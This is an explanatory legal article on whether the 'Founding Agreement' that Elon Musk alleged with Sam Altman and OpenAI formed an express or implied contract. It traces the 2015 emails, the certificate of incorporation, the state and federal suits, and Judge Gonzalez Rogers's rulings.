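# The alleged "Founding Agreement" in Musk v. OpenAI

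## The dispute, the two lawsuits and the contract law behind them

The "Founding Agreement" is Elon Musk's name for a bargain he says OpenAI's founders struck in 2015. Under it, their new artificial intelligence laboratory would be a nonprofit working for the benefit of humanity, and it would be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for anyone to use and build on. Musk says that two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, agreed to this and later broke their word. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI deny that any such agreement existed. No single document bears that title. Musk sued over it twice, in a California state court in February 2024 and in a federal court that August. The second suit went to trial, and in May 2026 a judge dismissed it after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Bennett and Holmes in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI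 and Sam Altman*.

Musk's lawyers set out the exact wording of the alleged agreement in the first suit. The state *Complaint* (Chu, Heinrich, Jablon and colleagues, 2024) alleged that the three men had agreed that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to handle as wide a variety of tasks as a human can) for humanity, not for a company seeking to maximize shareholder profits. According to the complaint, they also agreed that the laboratory would be "open-source, balancing only countervailing safety considerations". Commercial advantage would not be a reason for secrecy. OpenAI's lawyers answered within a week in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (Eth, Tangri, Wiener and colleagues, 2024): "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk." They called it a fiction that Musk had made up to claim a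 share in the success of an organization he had abandoned.

### The parties, and why a donor sued over a contract

Musk, the head of Tesla, co-chaired OpenAI's board with Altman at the start and was OpenAI's largest donor in its early years. He left the board in February 2018 and later started xAI, a for-profit AI company. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for start-ups, when he proposed the laboratory to Musk in 2015. He became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Brockman was OpenAI's first chief technology officer and is now its president.

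OpenAI, Inc. is the nonprofit corporation that the founders set up in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced three days later. In everyday use, "OpenAI" also covers the for-profit companies later formed under the nonprofit. The nonprofit changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when the group reorganized. It then held 26% of the main business, OpenAI Group PBC, according to Local News Matters' *Before the bell rings* (2026).

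Chan, Beaty and O'Brien (2024) report in *Sam Altman is 'perverting' OpenAI's mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* that OpenAI filed papers for a for-profit arm in 2018 and began moving most of its staff there, with the nonprofit's board still in charge. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and got exclusive rights to OpenAI's models the following year. Musk's lawyers dated the breach to 2023 rather than to any of these earlier commercial steps. That year, OpenAI released its model GPT-4 without publishing how it worked, and the board fired Altman in November, only for him to return within days with a mostly new board on which Microsoft had an observer's seat. Until then, they said, OpenAI had still been publishing its research, including the full version of GPT-2 and a detailed paper on GPT-3. The choice of year would matter later, because the deadline for suing runs from when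 a claim arises or when the plaintiff should have discovered it.

Musk's complaint may have been about a contract because few people can sue a charity's directors for ignoring its purpose, which would seem the more natural claim. OpenAI, Inc. has no shareholders and, under its certificate of incorporation, no members. Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, told Chan and colleagues that in general only other directors, or an official such as the attorney general, can sue a charity's directors for straying from the mission. She said it would be worrying if every donor could. By 2024 Musk was no longer a director or a donor.

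A contract can avoid that obstacle, because a person who receives a binding promise can sue on it in their own name, even if they have no role in the organization that made it. It can also allow specific performance, a court order to keep the promise instead of paying damages for breaking it. Much therefore depended on whether the 2015 understanding was a contract with Musk or only a shared description of the charity's purpose.

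Local News Matters reported that before suing in federal court, Musk also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for permission to sue on OpenAI's behalf, and that he named Bonta in the case as an "involuntary party" when Bonta did not answer. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told the federal court in December 2024 that she was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's lawyers gave a different account of why Musk sued. In their *Application for Complex Designation*, they wrote that he had supported a for-profit structure as long as he controlled it, had left when he did not get his way, and was now using the courts to help a competitor. Such a motive would not defeat a contract claim, but it bears on what the founders understood one another to be promising, which is why OpenAI repeated the charge at every stage.

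### The San Francisco suit, February to June 2024

Musk filed the first suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024, as case CGC-24-612746, against Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities. Its five counts were breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a claim to enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a bargain), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition, and an accounting of how OpenAI had spent the donations. All five drew on the same alleged promises.

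In the state *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers asked for unusual remedies: an order requiring OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public, and another forbidding it to use the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else. They also asked the judge to declare that GPT-4 was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI. They said Musk would give any damages to charity. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Chan and colleagues that the claims were unlikely to succeed but that winning might not be the point, since the suit put Musk's version of OpenAI's history on the record.

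Little happened in court. On 6 March OpenAI asked for a "complex" designation, which gives a case to one judge from start to finish. The court agreed on 18 April and assigned the case to Judge Ethan P. Schulman. On 3 May Musk's side moved to replace him in *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (Chu, Heinrich, Jablon and colleagues, 2024). California lets a party do this once, on a sworn statement that the judge is prejudiced. The statement in this case included no supporting facts. Local News Matters reported Schulman's departure in *Judge assigned to handle Musk AI litigation abruptly disqualifies himself*, and Robins-Early (2024) attributed it to the challenge in *Elon Musk abruptly withdraws lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI*.

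OpenAI had meanwhile filed a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out claims that would fail even if every fact alleged were true. Its lawyers argued that Musk had not shown a written, oral or implied contract, and that he was suing on an agreement he "cannot even plead into existence". Another judge of the same court was due to hear the motion on Wednesday 12 June 2024. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyers filed a four-page pre-printed form the day before, withdrawing the case "without prejudice", which left Musk free to bring it again there or elsewhere. Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024) noted that they gave no reason, and Associated Press' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* reported that nobody came to court for Musk the next day.

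Given the timing, Musk's side may have expected to lose the hearing, but this is only a guess. The state court never ruled on the contract claim, so neither side can cite the first suit as a decision on whether the Founding Agreement existed.

### The federal suit, from August 2024

Eight weeks later, on 5 August 2024, Musk sued again, this time in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California. The federal *Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) ran to 83 pages and fifteen counts. It put promissory fraud first, alleging that Altman had made promises he did not mean to keep. It also added claims under the federal racketeering statute, known as RICO, which Congress wrote with organized crime in mind. The contract claims now came further down, split into separate counts. Count six was breach of an express contract, count seven breach of an implied-in-fact contract,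 and count nine quasi-contract or unjust enrichment. The state suit had covered the claims in counts six and seven with a single count of breach of contract.

In October 2024, OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to dismiss this suit too, describing the "carcass" of the Founding Agreement as "now lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The contract claims did come at the back of the complaint, but that does not show they were weaker than before. Separating express from implied terms arguably gave Musk two chances instead of one.

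Toberoff attributed the move to federal court to the racketeering claims, which arise under federal law, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk drags OpenAI into federal court*. He and Parkkinen also pleaded a second ground for federal jurisdiction, that the parties were citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. If that was right, the court could have heard the contract claims even without the racketeering claims.

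The original papers in the federal suit carry the number 3:24-cv-04722, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the case as 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Sources also differ on the number of claims. The original complaint had fifteen counts, and Musk amended it in November 2024. Local News Matters reports 26 claims, which is consistent with the amended version.

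### Who represented Musk

Musk used different lawyers for the two suits. The six named on the state complaint of February 2024, with Morgan Chu listed first, all belonged to Irell & Manella, a Los Angeles firm. The same six appear on the motion against Judge Schulman in May, where one of them, Iian Jablon, swore that Irell & Manella was Musk's counsel of record. Neither filing lists Marc Toberoff or his firm. Toberoff filed the second suit, and told The New York Times when he did so that "the previous suit lacked teeth".

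Toberoff & Associates, of Malibu, filed the federal complaint. By the 2026 trial a third firm, MoloLamken, had taken the lead, and its lawyer Steven Molo cross-examined Altman, according to Lawdragon's *Built for Trials Like This* (2026). Toberoff still took part in the trial. *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 1 May Gonzalez Rogers criticized him for drawing out "waste of time" testimony about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI.

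OpenAI changed its lawyers much less than Musk did. Morrison & Foerster and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz were on its first filing in March 2024, and lawyers from both firms were on the defence side at trial. The lawyers who first put the alleged Founding Agreement into words for Musk were not the ones who argued his case to the jury.

### What makes a contract, and what does not need one

Suppose Ben wants to start a tool library. He writes to Ruth that if she gives him $5,000 for tools, he will lend them free to anyone in his town for five years. Ruth writes back "Agreed" and sends the money.

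Ben and Ruth have a contract. Ben made an offer, a proposal that Ruth could turn into a deal by saying yes, and Ruth accepted it. Ruth gave money and Ben gave a promise, each in exchange for the other, which lawyers call consideration. The terms are definite enough for a judge to tell whether Ben has kept them, since "free", "anyone in town" and "five years" can all be checked.

Small changes to this example would leave Ben and Ruth without a contract. If Ben had written only that he hoped to do the town some good with tools, there would have been no definite promise for Ruth to agree to. If Ruth had first sent the money as a present, and Ben had thanked her by promising free lending, she would have paid nothing for his promise, and a court would generally not enforce it as a contract. Musk's claim raised similar questions about whether emails that set out a mission and a certificate that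 created a charity contained a definite promise, and whether anything was given in exchange for it.

Ruth and Ben put their terms in words, so theirs is an express contract. An implied-in-fact contract is equally valid and requires the same agreement and exchange, but it is proved by what people did. Suppose instead that Ruth and Ben never discussed terms. Every spring Ruth pays for new tools, and Ben sends her a list of what he bought and lends them out for free. One year he starts charging. Ruth stops paying, Ben drops the charge, and Ruth pays again. A judge could conclude that both of them understood the money as payment for keeping the lending free, or that Ruth likes free libraries and was making gifts she was free to stop. If Ruth sues, she must show that a bargain is the more likely explanation.

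Unjust enrichment, which lawyers also confusingly call quasi-contract, is a claim that does not require a contract. Ruth gives Ben $5,000 because he has told her the library will be free, and Ben puts the tools into a rental business that he owns. Ruth can ask a court to make Ben hand over the benefit that it would be unjust for him to keep, but she cannot get her five years of free lending.

A charitable trust arises from the gift itself, when Ruth gives Ben the $5,000 to hold for lending tools free to the townspeople. Ben is the legal owner, but he must use the money for that purpose and may not use the tools for his own profit. He need not have promised Ruth anything in return, though the purpose has to be clear enough to bind him. Because the trust is for the townspeople's benefit, the attorney general usually enforces it, and whether Ruth can sue as the donor is a separate dispute. If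 she can and wins, the money goes back to lending tools, not to Ruth.

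## Whether the 2015 emails and the certificate made an express contract

Ruth and Ben had a contract because Ben made a definite proposal and Ruth replied "Agreed". Musk sent a similar-looking email on 24 June 2015, when he answered Altman's plan for an AI laboratory with "Agree on all". His claim to an express contract depended largely on what "all" covered and what the founders' other documents added.

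The state *Complaint* sets out two terms of the alleged agreement in paragraph 24. The laboratory "would be a non-profit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity", and it "would be open-source, balancing only countervailing safety considerations". Under the second term, OpenAI could withhold technology for safety reasons but not for profit.

The lawyers said the founders had "memorialized" (recorded) this agreement in the certificate of incorporation and in numerous written communications over several years. They quoted only the certificate and the June exchange in the contract count, and included the other 2015 documents in their account of events.

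### The emails

Altman wrote first, on 25 May. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and would rather someone other than Google developed it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which it could structure so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the staff earned start-up-like rewards if it worked. Musk replied: "Probably worth a conversation." Of the 2015 emails that Musk's lawyers quoted, Altman's is the only one that contains the word "nonprofit", and Musk agreed only to discuss the proposal.

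The June email was more detailed, with five numbered points, and Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces it in full. Musk's lawyers quoted from two of the points. In these, Altman proposed that the laboratory aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety a "first-class requirement", and that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world".

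Their quotation stops mid-sentence. Altman went on to write that where it was not obvious how to apply that phrase, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning a board of Musk, himself and three others. Two sentences later he proposed an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". The full email therefore does mention open source, but as a question the founders had yet to settle. If "Agree on all" made a contract, Musk agreed only to keep talking about openness. His lawyers did attach the email to the complaint as an exhibit, so the court could see the missing lines.

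Altman wrote of a "foundation" in June, which suggests a nonprofit, but he neither promised that it would stay one nor asked Musk for money. He did ask whether Musk would be involved beyond governance, perhaps by visiting once a month, and added that Musk's public support alone would help with recruiting.

By November the plan had changed. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit on November 20, with a board made up of Musk, himself, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. Musk answered that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp", meaning an ordinary business corporation, "with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI (2024) later published this reply to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the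 start. The reply counts against June as the date of the bargain, because five months later Musk was still arguing about a term he had supposedly accepted. It does not prove that he never agreed to a nonprofit, since the founders went on to set one up and he funded it.

Two days later, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He hoped the group would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added in brackets that he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk liked the draft but wanted a figure larger than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

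This is the clearest promise in the 2015 emails, and Musk made it. Brockman had only expressed a hope. Musk did not say that the money depended on the laboratory staying nonprofit or publishing its work.

### The certificate and the announcement

The certificate of incorporation, filed on 8 December, is much firmer about nonprofit status than any of the emails. Under Article Third, OpenAI, Inc. "shall be a nonprofit corporation" with the specific purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and the resulting technology "will benefit the public". Under Article Fifth, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its Article Third purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation dissolves, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt nonprofit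 or to a government for a public purpose.

The certificate's wording on openness is looser. Under it, OpenAI, Inc. "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Will seek to" is a commitment to try, and "when applicable" leaves someone, presumably the board, to decide when. The agreement alleged in paragraph 24 of Musk's complaint allowed secrecy only for safety reasons, but a board could read the certificate as allowing it for other reasons too.

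Only Jonathan Levy signed the certificate, as incorporator, the person who files the papers that create a corporation. It does not mention Musk, Altman or Brockman, and it contains no promise to a donor. A charity may have to follow its stated purposes without owing that duty to any one person, which is why Musk later argued that the certificate's wording helped to create a charitable trust.

Three days later OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and it would share any patents with the world. The sentence on patents comes closest to an unqualified promise of openness, but the founders addressed it to the general public, and Musk helped write the announcement. On 8 December he had sent Altman his own draft of the opening,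 explaining that "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, later counted his role in writing the announcement against him on a separate claim of false advertising, because a person cannot easily claim that his own statement misled him.

### Testing the papers as a contract

Only the June exchange looks like a proposal followed by an acceptance. Brockman took no part in it. According to the complaint's chronology, Altman approached him about the project afterwards. OpenAI, Inc. was formed more than five months after the exchange. A contract made that day could have bound at most Altman and Musk, yet in the state suit Musk's lawyers brought the contract claim against every defendant, including companies formed between 2018 and 2023.

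The terms are a bigger difficulty. A judge could tell whether Ben was lending tools free to people in his town, but to rule on whether OpenAI had kept the June bargain, a judge would have to decide what the good of the world required, which Altman's email left to five people. The nonprofit term is easier to judge, because the certificate states it plainly and anyone can check whether a corporation is a nonprofit. But OpenAI, Inc. was still a nonprofit when Musk sued. His complaint was about what it did through the for-profit companies beneath it, and neither the emails nor the certificate contains a rule against having such companies.

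A contract also requires an exchange. Ruth's $5,000 counted because Ben had asked for it in return for his promise. Musk's lawyers said he had given money, research advice and help with recruiting "in exchange and as consideration for" the Founding Agreement. He did give a great deal. His lawyers put his donations at over $15 million in 2016 and more than $44 million by September 2020, and they said a telephone call from him brought Sutskever to OpenAI. But no one wrote in 2015 that Musk would pay if OpenAI stayed nonprofit and open. The nearest thing is the 22 November thread, in which Musk approved a draft of the announcement and pledged money in one message, without making either depend on the other.

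The $1 billion raises a further problem because OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims against Musk that he never met this commitment, "not even close". If the pledge was his side of the bargain, OpenAI could argue that he had not performed it, and a plaintiff suing on a contract must show that he performed or was excused. Musk had offered only to cover what others did not provide, which weakens this argument. The public announcement presented the $1 billion as the joint commitment of several funders and added that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk's lawyers avoided the issue by not naming a sum when they pleaded that he was to contribute money.

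The state suit's second count, promissory estoppel, did not require an exchange. Musk's lawyers alleged that the defendants had repeatedly promised Musk both terms, expecting him to give money and time in return, and that he had given both. If the court would not enforce the promises, they wanted it to order repayment of the donations they said OpenAI had misused, plus the public's losses. The count avoided the problem of the missing bargain but not that of the vague wording, because Musk still had to show a clear promise. Toberoff and Parkkinen left the count out of the federal suit.

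### The breaches, and the federal version of the claim

In the state *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers listed three breaches, all from 2023:

- OpenAI licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft.
- It kept GPT-4's architecture, hardware and training methods secret, and charged the public to use the model.
- It let Microsoft occupy a seat on the nonprofit's board.

The first of these depended on the claim that GPT-4 already was AGI, because Musk's lawyers accepted that OpenAI could license technology short of AGI to Microsoft. They cited Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The third was overstated, since elsewhere in the same document the lawyers described Microsoft's place as an observer's seat. The vague terms mattered even more because Musk wanted specific performance, and a judge who orders someone to keep a promise has to say what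 keeping it involves.

Toberoff and Parkkinen rewrote the claim for the federal *Complaint* of August 2024. They now alleged that the agreement was in "a series of express written correspondence in 2015" between Altman and Musk. They dropped Brockman from this count and sued only Altman and OpenAI, Inc. on it. They alleged that OpenAI, Inc. had "ratified and/or adopted" the agreement under Altman's leadership, to explain how emails written before the corporation existed could bind it. They moved the certificate to the separate count for an implied contract, where they used it as evidence that OpenAI had reaffirmed its promises.

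They also changed the open-source term, so that OpenAI would now make its technology "largely open source, subject only to genuine safety considerations". "Largely" fits better with Altman's talk of deciding which work to release, but it is harder to enforce, because a judge would have to decide how much was enough. The list of breaches grew from three to six and now included secrecy about later versions of GPT-4, deals with businesses in which Altman had a stake, and the plan to turn the nonprofit into a fully commercial company. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* of November 2024, express contract became the first count, which is why the judge's ruling refers to it as Count I.

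### OpenAI's denial and Musk's reply

OpenAI's lawyers began by arguing, in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation*, filed in March 2024, that the certificate and emails "on their face show no promises to Musk". They noted that Musk had said the agreement had been "memorialized" but had not included "any actual agreement" in his papers, and that he gave inconsistent accounts of which documents recorded it. They also said he had never alleged that his donations "were conditioned on Defendants following a specific business plan".

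This last point was slightly overstated, because Musk's lawyers did allege in the promissory estoppel count that he gave "on the condition that" OpenAI would remain a nonprofit dedicated to safe, open-source AGI. But they cited no document in which he had set that condition in 2015, so OpenAI's objection still counted against a claim based on written words.

Three weeks later OpenAI filed its demurrer, the California name for a motion to dismiss. Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024) reported OpenAI's argument that the founding agreement was "make-believe" and that the complaint was so vague that readers had to guess what Musk was alleging. OpenAI also asked the court to strike his requests for rulings on whether its technology was AGI. The complaint named Q*, an unreleased project, and according to Local News Matters, OpenAI argued that Musk did not even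 know what it was. CryptoSlate reported that in its federal motion that October, OpenAI described the 2015 correspondence as informal, early-stage talks about its mission that did not oblige it to open-source its technology or avoid for-profit partners.

Musk's lawyers replied to the demurrer that a contract can be spread over several documents that a court reads together. They cited an earlier case in which the terms of a corporate charter had supported a contract claim, Local News Matters reported, and argued that whether a contract existed was a question of fact to be decided after each side had seen the other's evidence. They were right that a contract need not be a single signed paper. But reading documents together can only combine the promises already in them, and it does not supply the missing statement that Musk gave his money in exchange for openness.

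Calderón Gómez, of Cardozo Law School, told Fortune in October 2024 that Musk would have "a very strong case" if he had the Founding Agreement. He thought Musk should present himself more as a cofounder who had signed a binding document than as a donor. Nobody had produced such a document, and the certificate carries only Levy's signature. Geeta Kohli Tewari, of Delaware Law School, was more sceptical. She told Fortune (2025) that Musk was like a parent who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking, and stressed the position of a donor without a binding contract.

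The deadline for suing mattered less to this count than it would at trial. California allows four years to sue on a written contract and two on an unwritten one. Musk's lawyers dated the breach to 2023, which would put both suits in time. They also alleged in the federal complaint that the defendants had hidden what they were doing, which would help Musk if a court dated the breach earlier. Gonzalez Rogers considered a deadline only for the fraud claim. OpenAI argued that a three-year limit had started to run in 2019, when Altman told Musk about the first for-profit company, but she found that she could not decide this on the record before her.

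### The dismissal of Count I

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the express-contract claim on 1 May 2025. She wrote that a plaintiff must allege that a contract exists, that he performed his part or had an excuse, that the defendant broke it, and that this harmed him. She quoted California's Civil Code, which defines an express contract as one "stated in words". Both sides agreed that no single document was the contract. She wrote that Musk "at best" argued that emails with various defendants between 2015 and 2019 formed one, and she rejected that argument.

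The judge did not go through the emails or say which element of a contract they lacked. She may have found the promises too vague, seen no exchange, or thought that four years of scattered messages could not amount to a single express agreement. She did not set a general rule that several emails can never form a contract, and on a motion to dismiss she did not need to weigh evidence. In an earlier order she had called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI made legally binding promises at all. She now ruled for OpenAI on the express contract but let Musk continue with his claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied one.

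The judge let Musk rewrite some of the other claims she dismissed, including the racketeering claims, but not this one. The *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025), filed three weeks later, still listed breach of express contract as Count I. Musk's lawyers acknowledged in a footnote that the judge had dismissed the claim for good. They said they had kept the text because later counts relied on it and would have to be rewritten without it. The surviving claims for implied contract and constructive fraud both refer back to Count I for their lists of what OpenAI did wrong, and the constructive fraud claim also takes its list of promises from there. The lawyers added that under *Lacey v. Maricopa County*, a 2012 federal appeals decision, a plaintiff does not have to plead a claim dismissed this way again to preserve it.

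## Whether later conduct made an implied contract

Musk's lawyers pleaded a second contract theory as an alternative. If the court found no agreement in the founders' emails, it could still find one in how they behaved. Musk had to show that he gave money and help in return for a commitment that OpenAI would stay nonprofit and open, and that Altman and OpenAI understood this at the time.

### The conduct Musk pleaded

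The implied-in-fact contract claim was Count II in both amended complaints, and its substance did not change between them. The plaintiffs brought it only against Altman and OpenAI, Inc.

According to Musk, Altman proposed a nonprofit that would make its findings open source. Musk agreed, promised his time, name and contacts in return, and gave money. Until 2020, Altman and OpenAI repeated their promises in the certificate, in online announcements, in "countless communications" to him, and in the Charter, a statement of OpenAI's principles that it sent him. They also kept the promises at first by publishing their research on the early GPT models. He alleged that each side knew, or had reason to know, that the other would take this conduct as a sign of agreement. For the breaches, his lawyers referred to the list in Count I.

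The early publishing gives Musk only limited support, because OpenAI would have published whether it owed him openness or was simply following its own announcement, which encouraged researchers to publish. The certificate has a similar weakness, because OpenAI later changed it. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) quoted an amended version from April 2020, which says the corporation "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit, where the original said "open source". Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent when OpenAI made the change. If he had a contract, the change may have been a step towards breaking it, but it also suggests that the people running OpenAI did not think they owed the old wording to a donor.

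### What Musk gave

Musk repeated the first suit's total of more than $44 million, and added that over $15 million of it came in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, from January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers put the total at about $38 million and treated that figure as undisputed. Of this, $12.7 million paid for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020. Musk gave much of the rest in 2016 and 2017, at $5 million a quarter. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* also used the $38 million figure after the trial.

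The complaint's total for Musk's contributions is about $6 million higher than the order's, and neither document explains the difference. The office rent does not account for it, because the order's lower total includes the rent. The judge found that Musk gave just under $10 million after he left the board in February 2018, all of it for the office, which leaves about $28 million for the earlier period. The complaint's figures come to about $35 million for 2016 and 2017 and roughly $9 million for later years. The two accounts therefore nearly agree on what he gave after leaving, and the gap comes from the first two years. The difference would affect how much money he could recover, but either total would be enough to support a contract if he gave it in exchange for a promise.

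According to the complaint, Musk provided most of OpenAI's funding in its first several years. OpenAI says it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. By that figure, Musk's share over the whole period was between 29% and 33%, depending on which total for his contributions is right. He may still have given the majority early on, if other donors gave most of their money later.

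The way Musk gave the money counts against the contract theory. He first gave through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, in which a donor gives up ownership of the money but can recommend where it goes. The terms he accepted described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable", which is hard to reconcile with payment in exchange for a promise. Musk could answer that he gave the money to the funds unconditionally but recommended sending it to OpenAI because of what Altman had promised. The judge noted that no party had identified an instance in which an intermediary failed to pass the money on when directed.

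Musk also gave his time. On the day OpenAI was announced, he told Altman and Brockman that helping to recruit would be his "absolute top priority 24/7". His lawyers credited him with hiring the researchers Sutskever, Tim Salimans and Filip Wolski despite generous counter-offers from Google. This work was valuable, but it is weak evidence of a bargain, because the co-chair of a new laboratory would want to recruit for it even if no one had promised him anything.

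### The exchange of September 2017

Nobody wrote in 2015 that Musk's money depended on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, but Musk wrote something close to that on 20 September 2017. By then the founders had come to think that donations would not cover the cost of building AGI, and were discussing a for-profit structure. Musk told the others to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up.

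Altman replied the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, then reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit" and that Brockman also wanted to continue with that structure.

Musk's lawyers treated this as reaffirming and adding to the 2015 agreement. They pleaded that by 22 September Altman had "made a firm commitment" to continue as a nonprofit, in exchange for Musk's continued funding. This is the best evidence of an exchange in the case, because Musk named a condition and Altman answered him within a day.

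The phrase "firm commitment" comes from Musk's demand. Altman wrote only that he was enthusiastic, and OpenAI later argued, in response to the fraud claim, that such statements were at best expressions of present feeling. The demand is also unclear, because a "commitment to stay" could mean that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit or that Altman and Brockman would stay at OpenAI. Musk did not say how long the commitment would last, and he did not mention open source.

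The later assurances were no firmer. In November 2017 Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk ideas for raising more charitable money, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit". Brockman was more doubtful in his private notes. Those notes became important to the fraud claims, but they matter less to an implied contract, which depends mainly on what the parties show each other.

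Musk's contributions after September 2017 are also open to argument. OpenAI's lawyers said he had stopped his significant funding in August, a month before the ultimatum. The quarterly payments ended that year, but he kept paying the rent. Musk testified that he agreed to go on funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was". Nearly $10 million in rent could count as his side of a bargain, or equally as a departing founder's help to a charity he still liked. When he resigned in February 2018, he agreed to "continue to donate and advise".

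### The conduct on OpenAI's side

OpenAI relied on other parts of the same history. The earliest is an email exchange from January 2016, which it published in March 2024 in its public answer to the first lawsuit. Musk replied "Yup" to an email in which Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever explained that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

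Musk can partly answer this because the alleged agreement always had an exception for safety, and Sutskever worried that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. But Sutskever also said that sharing was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. He described openness as a policy that OpenAI could drop when it stopped being useful, and Musk did not object.

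OpenAI also argued that Musk had himself considered a for-profit future. Its lawyers had said since the first suit that he supported one as long as he controlled it. In the complaint, Musk's lawyers instead said that Altman and Brockman had pressed for the change, and that Musk had only "briefly toyed" with having Tesla fund OpenAI, to solve its money problems while keeping its mission. The judge wrote in a January 2026 summary that Musk had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but had insisted throughout the talks that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

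The judge placed Musk's Tesla proposal among the 2017 talks in one passage and in February 2018 in another. If the later date is right, Musk suggested tying OpenAI to a publicly traded car company months after demanding that it continue as a nonprofit. That would make it harder to believe that he regarded the nonprofit structure as settled, though it would not have released OpenAI from a contract.

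After he left the board, Musk mostly did not react when Altman told him about OpenAI LP, the new for-profit company. Altman sent him a draft term sheet on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. On 11 March, after press coverage of the company, Musk asked Altman to make it clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in it.

OpenAI's lawyers took this as proof that Musk knew about the company and protected his own position without complaining that he had been wronged. His lawyers said he wrote "with evident displeasure". In the request itself, Musk neither objected nor consented. Still, if he believed he had a contract against running OpenAI for profit, this was an obvious occasion to mention it, and he kept paying the rent for another eighteen months.

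Musk's main reply was that he did not know enough to object. Altman had told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman gave him the details of the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI set "north of $250 billion", or told him that the nonprofit had moved out substantially all its assets. Musk's lawyers also wrote that there was "little concern" with using a for-profit company to raise funds for a nonprofit, and called the problem "one of degree". This makes his silence in 2018 and 2019 easier to explain, but it also makes the alleged promise harder to define, because a court would have to determine from the founders' behavior how much commercial activity was too much.

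OpenAI's records do not mention a bargain either. Its 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk, and its tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations restricted in this way. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had access to those filings and accounts and did not object. Because OpenAI prepared the documents, they are better evidence of what it believed than of what Musk believed.

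Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge struck out 16 of OpenAI's 55 formal defenses, including claims that Musk had consented or failed to object, because she found them badly pleaded, irrelevant or repetitive. She did not find that Musk had objected, and she still included his silence in her account of the facts six months later.

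### The ruling of 1 May 2025

Gonzalez Rogers had much less than this before her when she ruled on Count II. She dismissed the express contract claim but wrote in the same order that Musk "adequately pleads in the alternative" an implied contract shown by the defendants' alleged conduct. He had also alleged the other elements of a contract claim. She wrote two sentences on the point and did not say which conduct persuaded her.

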